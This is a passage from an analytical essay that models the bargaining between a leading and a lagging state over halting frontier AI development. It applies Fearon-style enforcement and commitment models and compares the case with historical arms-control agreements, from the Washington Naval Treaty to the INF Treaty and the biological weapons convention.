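These figures assume that each side considers only the current fallbacks. A far-sighted B would refuse 40 today if it expected to get 50 in seven months. Each side's inside option is what it would get if talks went on forever, which includes the months after B catches up. If both sides expect B to catch up and then stay level, A can expect only about 50 from the first day of its halt. If they expect B to go on to build its own seven-month lead, A can expect about 41.

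In that case B has no reason to stall, because A has to offer the worse terms immediately. Stalling is more likely if A refuses to concede now what it expects to lose later, or if the two governments disagree about how fast B will catch up. They could easily disagree. Z.ai placed its GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, while CAISI judged its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025.

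### What could slow the decline

The next table again uses the simpler assumption that each side considers only the current fallbacks. A month of lead is worth the same in every row.

| Assumption | A's share at the start | After 7 months | After 10.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-month lead, B closes one month per month | 60 | 50 | 45 |
| Lead is only four months | 55.7 | 45.7 | 40.7 |
| Lead is 14 months | 70 | 60 | 55 |
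| B closes half a month per month | 60 | 55 | 52.5 |
| Half of A's advantage comes from chips that it keeps | 60 | 55 | 52.5 |
| A resumes after three months | 60 | 55.7 | 55.7 |

#### B loses models to copy

B might slow down if A stopped releasing better models. Many people in the industry believe that Chinese companies rely on distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers, although several deny it. Tom's Hardware reported that American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation and that DeepSeek was struggling with them. Interconnects doubts that distillation explains much of China's progress. Z.ai attributes its latest model's gains to more computing power and a wider range of training tasks, which a company can't simply copy from another model's answers.

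Chinese companies also have too few advanced chips. Qian considers this their main constraint and thinks neither cheap electricity nor a large pool of scientists would make up for it during an American slowdown. But Chinese companies already face this shortage, and a steady seven-month gap means they have been advancing at about the American pace despite it. So unless the shortage gets worse, it alone is no reason to expect them to close the gap by less than one month for each month of an American halt.

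Talent could matter more in a complete halt than in the slowdown Qian has in mind. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Qian attributes this to pay, computing power and the chance to work at the frontier. A complete halt would remove that chance and might reduce pay and computing power.

#### A keeps its chips

A halted leader with more chips than its rival could progress faster after restarting, so its fallback would weaken more slowly than its lead in models. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing power. Anthropic calls the democracies' lead in computing substantial and says computing is the most important ingredient of frontier models, though the company has a commercial interest in keeping that lead.

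The advantage could shrink during a long halt, since DeepSeek is already adapting its software to chips made by the Chinese company Huawei. A's own chips would also make B more suspicious of A, because A could use them to resume quickly after signing a treaty.

#### B comes to fear catastrophe

B would stop stalling if it thought its own development was dangerous enough. Suppose B expects to get 40 from a treaty today, and a catastrophe would leave it with zero. With a 10% discount rate, B would settle immediately if it put the risk from continuing above about 2.7% a month, or 28% a year. If catastrophe counts as −100, the threshold falls to about 0.8% a month, or 9% a year. This lower threshold is within the range of many AI researchers' estimates, but there is little evidence that the Chinese government thinks the risk is that high.

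#### A sets a date for resuming

A deadline limits A's losses. If A resumes after three months and then matches B's pace, its lead stays at four months and its share at 55.7. Even if both governments foresee this from the start, A can expect a share of about 56. B still gains by waiting until just before the deadline, so A should expect little progress before then. As with any reversible halt used as a threat, the deadline works only if B believes A will restart.

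### The declining state changes during a halt

While A races, B is the declining state if it expects A's AI to speed up A's research and widen A's lead. B then has a motive for preventive action, such as sabotage. A's halt removes this motive, a benefit that the bargaining models leave out. But the halt also makes A the declining state for as long as B continues.

A's easiest preventive action is to start racing again, which would cost it much less than attacking B. Suppose both sides then advance at the same pace, so the balance of power doesn't change, and racing costs each side a fixed amount every year. Bargaining then fails under the same condition that Powell gives for war, with the costs of racing in place of the costs of fighting.

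In the running example, B's power rises from 0.5 within a year and A holds the bargaining power afterwards. The threshold for fighting was 0.73. If racing lowers each side's payoff by only 0.02, A restarts once it expects B's power to exceed 0.57. If racing lowers each side's payoff by 0.2 because it risks catastrophe, A stays halted unless it expects B's power to exceed 0.94.

Fear of catastrophe therefore makes a unilateral halt last longer, even though it weakens A's threat to resume.

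Time pressure grows as B approaches. Qian quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead before China pulls ahead. If restarting takes two months, a leader with a seven-month lead has to decide to restart within five months to keep any of it, and a leader with a four-month lead has to decide within two. A government that is unsure of the size of its lead may restart sooner to be safe.

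If A restarts, B may again become the declining state and regain its preventive motive. If both sides agreed early to stop while they negotiated a permanent treaty, they would avoid these reversals and preserve most of A's lead.

### A weaker leader makes cheating more attractive

In the earlier example of the compliance condition, B got 50 from the treaty, 90 from a successful breakout and 30 from a failed one.

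A long halt could raise B's payoff from a failed breakout. If A's research teams have dispersed and A needs a year to restart, B loses less when inspectors catch it cheating. If B's payoff from a failed breakout rises from 30 to 40, the highest chance of success at which B complies falls from one third to one fifth.

The change in terms partly offsets this. At the start of the halt, B would get 40 from a treaty and 30 if a secret project failed, so it would comply as long as the project's chance of success was no more than 17%. After seven months, it would get 50 from a treaty and 40 after a failed project, which raises the threshold to 20%. Waiting makes B slightly more reliable in this example, but only because A has conceded another 10 points. If B is also closer to superintelligence by then, it needs less time to finish a secret project, so the project is more likely to succeed.

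A could protect the treaty by keeping its teams together and its data centres ready to restart. This would also strengthen its bargaining position during the halt, but it would be expensive, and B would want the same right.

### Why patience helps enforcement but delays agreement

A treaty is easier to enforce if both sides care about the future, which political scientists call a long "shadow of the future". Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, showed that the same concern gives them a reason to bargain harder. His model has two phases:

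1. Two states choose between two deals, one better for each of them. Both hold out at a cost until one gives way.
2. The states then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Either can cheat and gain until the other detects it and responds. From then on, neither cooperates again.

Let the deal be worth 1 a year in total, with z as one state's share. The state gains a a year while it cheats undetected and loses c a year when there is no cooperation. With a discount rate r and a detection and response time Δ, it keeps to the deal if

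rΔ ≤ ln[(a + c)/(a − z)].

A patient state has a low discount rate r, so it can resist the temptation to cheat even if detection is slow. A state with a larger share also has more reason to comply, so an even split is the easiest to enforce if the two states lose equally from having no deal.

Patience has the opposite effect on the first phase. The better deal pays off for years, so it is worth more to a patient state, and such a state also loses less by waiting. If D is the difference between a state's shares under the two deals, and neither state gives way at once, the expected delay is

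D/[r(1 + c_A + c_B − D)].

Suppose the two possible deals are 60–40 and 40–60, so D is 0.2. Let cheating be worth 10 a year and let each state lose 0.2 a year without cooperation. The next table shows how the results change with the discount rate.

| Discount rate per year | Longest detection time at which either deal holds | Expected delay before agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14.5 months | 40 months |
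| 10% | 7.3 months | 20 months |
| 20% | 3.6 months | 10 months |
| 40% | 1.8 months | 5 months |

At a 10% discount rate, the expected delay is 20 months, almost three times the American lead. Two governments patient enough to keep a halt treaty might therefore take so long to agree on one that A would lose its lead first.

Under Fearon's enforcement condition, a state that loses less from having no deal needs a larger share to keep one. In the same example, with a detection time of seven months and a 10% discount rate, B complies if it gets at least 38% when it loses 0.2 a year without a deal. If that loss falls to 0.1 because B is catching up, B needs at least 47%, and if it falls to zero, B needs at least 57%. Deals that favour A thus become unenforceable as A's halt goes on, and A may have to make concessions to get a treaty that B would keep.

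If neither deal is enforceable, the states have no reason to negotiate seriously. They can hold out indefinitely or agree to something they don't intend to keep. The slow progress of the American and Chinese talks could therefore reflect the governments' doubt that anyone could enforce a halt, rather than hard bargaining over its terms.

#### Limits of Fearon's model

Fearon allows only two possible deals, although he accepts that states can usually find compromises between them. He justifies the restriction by noting that leaders may find it very difficult to make new proposals if they have to win over agencies and interest groups at home each time. In a halt treaty, changing the training limit is an obvious way to compromise, so the delays in the table may be too long.

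The model is also a poor guide to which side gives way. Suppose A loses 0.5 a year without a deal and B loses 0.1. If neither gives way at once, B gives way first 64% of the time, even though delay hurts it less. This happens because A will hold out while losing so much only if B is likely to give way soon. A halted leader would be unwise to rely on this result.

The biggest problem for AI treaties is that punishment comes only after the cheating. If a breakout gave B a decisive strategic advantage, A could no longer punish it, and patience would do little to protect the treaty.

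#### A shorter first treaty

States would have less at stake in the terms of a temporary treaty. Fearon notes that his argument also applies to agreements that states expect to last for a limited time. With a 10% discount rate, the difference between a good and a bad deal is worth only about 39% as much over five years as it would be if the deal lasted forever, and about 10% as much over one year.

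Short treaties could therefore be quicker to agree, and a mutual halt of even a year would stop A's terms from getting worse during further talks. This is an advantage of Finke's recommended five-year initial term. But a short treaty also gives each party less future cooperation to lose by cheating. Finke assumes an American lead of about seven months and thinks the incentives to sign may depend heavily on the size of that lead.

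### Combining the terms and the shift in power

In the baseline example, a two-month halt lowers A's share by about 3 points, and a 10.5-month halt by 15. A longer halt moves A from the first row of the next table to the second. A also belongs in the first row if halting improves its fallback, as it can in Roussel and colleagues' model. The columns depend on how suddenly AI changes the balance of power, which a government may not know until the shift is under way.

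| | Slow power shift | Fast power shift |
|---|---|---|
| **Small loss of fallback** | A can halt first without giving up much in the terms. A treaty can last if inspectors detect cheating in time. Slow bargaining is the main danger, because it can turn a small loss into a large one. | The terms barely change, but neither side can rely on the other's promises. A treaty has to limit AI development itself, with very fast detection. Without one, A restarts as soon as it expects B to pull ahead. |
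| **Large loss of fallback** | B gets better terms and gains by stalling, but the resulting treaty can last. A does better if it sets a credible date for resuming or gets B to stop during the talks. | A gets worse terms and has a strong motive to restart before the talks finish. B has more reason to cheat on any treaty they sign. A unilateral halt is unlikely to lead to a lasting treaty unless B soon halts too. |

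## What past arms negotiations show

States have tried both approaches open to a leader in AI. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States traded away weapons programmes that were still under way. In 1969, 1985 and 1991, one side stopped first and waited to see what the other would do. The results fit the bargaining models fairly well, but most cases have other explanations too.

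### The Washington Naval Treaty

In November 1921, US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened a conference in Washington by offering to scrap 15 large warships the United States was still building. In return, he wanted Britain and Japan to scrap some of their own ships and accept fixed limits. The resulting treaty set a ratio of 5:5:3 for the total tonnage of American, British and Japanese capital ships, the largest class of warship.

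The United States was the rising naval power and seemed to have the best fallback. If it finished its building programme, it would at least match Britain and leave Japan far behind. Japan could hardly build faster, because its navy already took about a third of the national budget. But Congress had become reluctant to pay for the American ships, so Hughes was partly trading away ships that might never have been finished anyway. If Congress had stopped construction before the conference, he would have had less to offer.

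Intercepted cables also helped Hughes. Japan asked for 70% of the American tonnage, but American codebreakers read instructions that allowed its delegates to retreat to 65% and finally to 60%. Hughes held out for 60% instead of splitting the difference at 65%, and got it. In exchange, the United States promised not to strengthen its bases in the Philippines and Guam, which the Japanese government had wanted if it had to accept 60%. The cables may therefore have mattered less than Japan's inability to afford a race.

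The promise about bases eased a commitment problem. American shipyards could outbuild Japan's whenever Congress chose to fund them, but without strong bases nearby, even a much larger American fleet would have had trouble fighting in Japanese waters.

The treaty had no inspections. Coe and Vaynman show that the navies relied on spies and newspapers instead, which was enough because a battleship took years to build, usually in plain view. The same powers failed to agree on limits for armies and aircraft, which would have required inspectors. Britain feared that inspectors would find out how low its stocks of war material had fallen, and the United States did not want Japan to learn about its defences in the Philippines.

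Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty ended two years later. Coe and Vaynman attribute the withdrawal to political change in Japan, where the armed forces had gained influence. Japan's navy had also grown stronger relative to the American one than the treaty's ratio implied, because Japan had built nearly up to its limits while the United States had stayed well below its own.

Japan's exit from the treaty also freed the United States to build more warships. In 1940, Congress authorised a 70% expansion of the navy, which threatened to leave Japan too far behind to catch up. The political scientist Jack Levy summarises Dale Copeland's argument that Japan chose war in 1941 preventively, because its leaders expected their country to decline. If Copeland is right, the treaty had been holding back the kind of shift in power that makes bargains fail. The American oil embargo of 1941 is a more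 immediate explanation for the timing of Japan's attack, although it too made Japan's leaders think that waiting would weaken them.

### Missile defence and the ABM Treaty

In 1969, President Nixon asked Congress to fund Safeguard, a system for shooting down incoming nuclear missiles. It survived in the Senate only because the vice-president broke a tie. The administration argued, among other things, that the United States would need something to trade away in negotiations with the Soviet Union, which was adding long-range missiles quickly while the number of American missile launchers stayed the same.

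The ABM Treaty limited each country to two missile-defence sites, with 100 interceptors at each. A companion agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years and left the Soviet Union with more of them. The Soviet Union therefore stopped its build-up of launchers, and the United States gave up most of a missile defence that Congress might have cancelled. The freeze did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, an area where the United States was ahead.

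It is hard to tell how much Safeguard mattered as a bargaining chip. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, argues that the Nixon administration pursued disarmament, stability and military advantage at once. If both governments already believed that missile defences would make a nuclear war more likely, they might have agreed to limit them even without an American programme to trade.

Better satellites are another explanation for the talks' success. In their appendix, Coe and Vaynman compare those talks with the Freeze, a 1964 proposal to hold missiles, bombers and missile defences at existing levels. The United States publicly called for inspections, which the Soviet Union rejected. American officials had privately concluded that they didn't want Soviet inspectors in their factories either. By 1972, each side could count the other's missile silos from space.

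However, the Freeze would also have locked in a Soviet numerical disadvantage that had disappeared by the later talks. Monitoring and the balance of power both changed between the two negotiations, so comparing them can't show which change made agreement possible. If the Soviets' catching up mattered more than better monitoring, China might likewise refuse any halt that kept it in second place, however good the verification.

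The ABM Treaty lasted 30 years, despite a serious Soviet violation. American satellites spotted a radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted that it was illegal. The United States withdrew in 2002, when it was far stronger than Russia and wanted to build new defences. The withdrawal is roughly what Fearon's theory predicts when power shifts after signing, except that the declining side had not foreseen the shift and did not fight to prevent it.

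### NATO's missiles and the INF Treaty

In the late 1970s, the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a mobile nuclear missile that could reach all of Western Europe. NATO had no comparable land-based missile. In December 1979, NATO decided to deploy 572 American missiles from 1983 and to negotiate in the meantime. The Soviet Union would therefore do well without a treaty as long as NATO never deployed its missiles.

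Large protests in Western Europe gave Soviet leaders reason to hope that the American missiles wouldn't be deployed there. The talks produced no agreement, the missiles arrived in late 1983, and the Soviet negotiators walked out. Four years later, the two sides signed a treaty banning all their land-based intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States destroyed 846.

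These terms were far better for NATO than anything the Soviet Union had offered before the deployment. The long delay resembles the one in Fernandez and Glazer's bargaining model, where one side has to carry out a costly threat before the other gives way. But Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, halfway between the deployment and the treaty. He wanted to reduce military spending and improve relations with the West, and he might have given up the missiles even if NATO had deployed fewer of its own. With only one treaty to study, nobody can separate the effect of the deployment from the effect of Gorbachev coming to power.

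Coe and Vaynman emphasise a third change, to the inspections. Mobile missiles could evade satellites by moving at night. In the first round of talks, the United States demanded inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised that it couldn't accept them on its own territory. In the second round, it proposed continuous access to a single factory, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing how the permitted ones worked. Soviet political leaders came to think that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

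Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* adds that political upheaval made each side less sure that the other would cheat. A government won't sign if it is certain its rival will cheat, but a deal with strong inspections becomes worth the risk once the odds of compliance look closer to even. In September 1987, American officials were still arguing about the new Soviet leaders' intentions. Gorbachev's advisers had meanwhile been studying Reagan's falling popularity and his party's losses in the 1986 midterms. Chinese officials may be asking similar questions about Trump after November's results.

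The United States publicly accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty in 2014, but the treaty lasted until the United States left in 2019. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, complains that Washington typically keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. A five-year delay would be far too long for a halt treaty. In the earlier example of Fearon's enforcement model, a deal between states with a 10% discount rate held only if detection and response together took no more than about seven months.

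### Biological weapons: a halt followed by secret violations

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969 and ordered the American stockpile destroyed, though no treaty required this. At the time, Britain was proposing a treaty that would ban only biological weapons, while the Soviet Union insisted that the same treaty cover chemical weapons. The Soviet government dropped this demand in 1971, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature the following year.

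The United States gave up very little by stopping first, so this apparent success is limited evidence for doing the same with AI. It had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and its officials thought biological weapons had little military use. They also worried that the American programme would encourage poorer countries to acquire a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The outside option principle implies that a state loses no leverage by giving up an alternative it would never have chosen. A state leading in AI would give up much more if it expected the technology to decide the balance of power.

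The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, and then greatly expanded its own weapons programme in secret. An anthrax outbreak near a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk raised suspicions in 1979, but Western governments had no detailed evidence until a senior Soviet scientist defected in 1989. A project has an even chance of staying hidden for 16 years if the monthly chance of detection is about 0.4%. If the monthly chance is 5%, the project's chance of staying hidden that long is less than one in 10,000.

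Suspicion may also have contributed. Former Soviet scientists recalled assuming that the American programme was continuing in secret. The United States had renounced its weapons without letting Soviet inspectors check, so its halt could do little to correct this belief. In the compliance model, a party that thinks the other is already cheating has less reason to keep its own promises.

In 1991, as the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme was becoming clear, the United States opposed adding routine inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, largely to protect its own defensive research, according to a study that Coe and Vaynman cite. Governments might likewise refuse inspections of their AI laboratories to protect the research there, even after the other side had cheated.

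### The Soviet test moratorium: a halt that nobody matched

The Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. Gorbachev extended the moratorium several times, and in 1986 he let a private group of American scientists set up seismometers near the main Soviet test site. The Reagan administration kept testing. It wanted to develop new warheads and missile defences, and it argued that the Soviet Union had stopped only after finishing a series of tests. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

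This case comes closest to what critics of a unilateral halt expect. The American government valued its own tests more than a Soviet halt, and it could benefit from the halt without giving anything in return. A treaty would have ended the American tests and added only some assurance that the Soviet halt would continue. The surplus from a treaty may well have been negative for the Reagan administration even before Gorbachev acted. If so, his halt did not lose him a treaty he could otherwise have had.

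The Soviet Union gave up fairly little by stopping its nuclear tests, because it could resume at any time with its laboratories intact. The moratorium also gained some support in the United States. In August 1986, the House of Representatives voted to deny funds for all but the smallest tests for a year if the Soviet Union kept up its restraint, but it dropped the measure before Reagan met Gorbachev in Reykjavik that October. The two governments began formal talks on testing in November 1987. Both sides had stopped testing by the end of 1992, but the Soviet Union had dissolved by then, so the earlier moratorium probably contributed little.

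### The withdrawals of 1991: a halt that the rival matched

In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its short-range nuclear weapons from its ground forces worldwide and remove them from its surface ships and attack submarines. He asked the Soviet Union to take similar steps but did not wait for an agreement. Gorbachev announced broadly matching measures eight days later. The two countries took thousands of nuclear weapons out of service without a treaty.

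A failed coup in Moscow had shown both governments how easily the Soviet Union could lose control of its warheads. Roussel and colleagues' model predicts that a rival will match a unilateral halt if it fears catastrophe enough, and here both sides feared the same catastrophe. The weapons had also lost much of their purpose, since many existed to stop an invasion across Germany and the Warsaw Pact had already dissolved. The Soviet Union was declining fast and badly needed Western help, so Gorbachev's fallback was poor whatever Bush did.

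The pledges were quick to make because they were not legally binding and had no inspections. The lack of inspections has also made it hard to establish how far Russia kept them. American officials later accused Russia of not carrying them out in full.

Iraq's experience shows that a state that disarms in secret can still be attacked. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. But it kept obstructing inspections, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that both hid weapons work and protected him. Coe and Vaynman argue that he feared the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. American leaders took his resistance as proof that he still had weapons, and invaded in 2003. A government that halts AI development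 but keeps inspectors out of its laboratories could likewise convince rivals that it is continuing.

### What statistical studies add

Individual cases can't show how often shifting power leads to conflict. In *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, Bell and Johnson (2015) tested the link on a larger scale. Leaders react to the power they expect a rival to have, but historical records don't measure those expectations directly. In their place, Bell and Johnson used a statistical model's forecasts of each state's future chance of winning a war. States were more likely to start a war against a state whose forecast had improved. This supports the commitment theory, as long as leaders' expectations resembled the forecasts.

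Preventive motives are fairly common among past wars. *Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* examined 79 major wars between states from 1816 to 1997 and estimated that about 23 of them (29%) were preventive or pre-emptive. Different definitions gave figures from 19% to 33%. The total includes pre-emptive wars, which states start because they expect an attack very soon. It also leaves out power shifts that passed peacefully, so it does not show how likely a given shift is to cause a war.

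Whether a shift in power leads to war seems to depend on its size and starting point. In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) had people play a two-stage bargaining game in a laboratory. The rising side made an offer in each stage, and the declining side could accept or fight. Smaller shifts between the stages led to fewer preventive wars, as the theory predicts. In *Unfair fights*, Schub found that preventive conflict is more likely when the declining state starts out much stronger than its rival, and that a rival reaching parity is not especially dangerous. Based on these findings, China closing an AI gap of several months would be less alarming than a weak country suddenly acquiring a decisive weapon.

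People fear that AI could cause an unlikely but extreme shift in power, and there is less evidence about shifts of this kind. A formal model in *Preventive war and sovereign debt* (2022) implies that they are more dangerous than likelier but milder ones. The paper uses data on pairs of major powers from 1816 to 1992 to test a different prediction, about the effect of interest rates on government debt.

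Few shifts in power in history have been as abrupt as the one in the running example. In *An Economic Theory of War*, Monteiro and Debs (2018) describe large and rapid economic shifts as "exceedingly rare". *Commitment Problems*, a teaching text that uses data on pairs of states from 1816 to 2010, gives a median yearly swing in power of 0.05, while the example assumed a jump of 0.4 in one year. Even if the two scales match only roughly, a forecast for AI has to extend the statistical results far beyond most of the data behind them.

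### How rare are arms control agreements?

Coe and Vaynman call arms control "exceedingly rare". The conflicts they study (Iraq, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War) account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, and in all of them the rivals left most of their weapons unlimited. Vaynman later counted about 225 agreements since 1713, fewer than one a year but somewhat more than the number of interstate wars.

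That count uses a broad definition that includes demilitarised zones and terms that victors imposed on defeated countries, such as the Treaty of Versailles. Few of the 225 resemble a halt treaty, in which two roughly equal rivals would both stop work on what each considers its most important new technology. The count also can't give a success rate, because nobody has listed all the agreements that states considered and abandoned.

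Most of the cases in this section are famous because the two sides eventually agreed, which makes negotiation look more promising than it was. The early attempt to control nuclear weapons, by contrast, failed. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* notes that the debate of the 1940s closely resembled the current one about AI. Many people thought the new technology threatened human survival, nobody was sure what it would do, and a race had already begun.

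In 1946, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. It proposed to put atomic energy under an international authority and to give up its bombs once controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to disarm first. Neither would rely on the other's promise, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Keeping a programme running is not enough to get a treaty, since the United States kept making bombs during the talks, and exploded two at Bikini Atoll a few weeks after its offer, without getting one.

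### Sequence, monitoring and the difference with AI

The next table compares the main cases.

| Case | Before agreement | How the other side could check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | United States kept building | Spies and newspapers | Treaty lasted until 1936 |
| ABM Treaty | United States kept building | Satellites | Treaty lasted until 2002 |
| INF Treaty | NATO deployed its missiles | Inspections and satellites | Treaty lasted until 2019 |
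| Biological weapons | United States stopped | Very little | Soviet Union signed, then cheated for years |
| Nuclear tests | Soviet Union stopped | Seismometers | No treaty, and testing resumed |
| Short-range nuclear weapons | United States stopped | Very little | Soviet Union reciprocated, though compliance is disputed |

All three treaties negotiated while a weapons programme continued lasted more than a decade. This seems to favour the critics of halting first, but these were also the treaties whose limits each side could check. The Biological Weapons Convention might have failed just as badly if the United States had kept its weapons until it signed. The test moratorium is the only case in which one side stopped, the other could tell, and no agreement followed. Six cases are too few to separate the effect of stopping first from the effects of monitoring, new leaders and the value of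 the weapons.

AI resembles the cases that were hard to monitor. Battleships and missile silos last for years, and a treaty can limit their number. Inspectors can also count chips and data centres, but not the algorithms that help determine what those chips can do. Coe and Vaynman's theory implies that warships should be easier to limit than cyberweapons of similar military importance, because warships are large and easy to distinguish from civilian technology.

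The failed talks on air forces in the 1920s and 1930s may be the closest parallel. Governments could not separate civilian from military aviation, since a factory that made airliners could soon switch to bombers. Coe and Vaynman suggest in a footnote that the powers could have solved a similar problem on land by banning all motor vehicles, civilian and military. Spies could then have spotted violations without the need for inspectors, but the economic loss could easily have been too great for any government to accept. Scher and colleagues' ban on all large training runs would involve the same trade-off.
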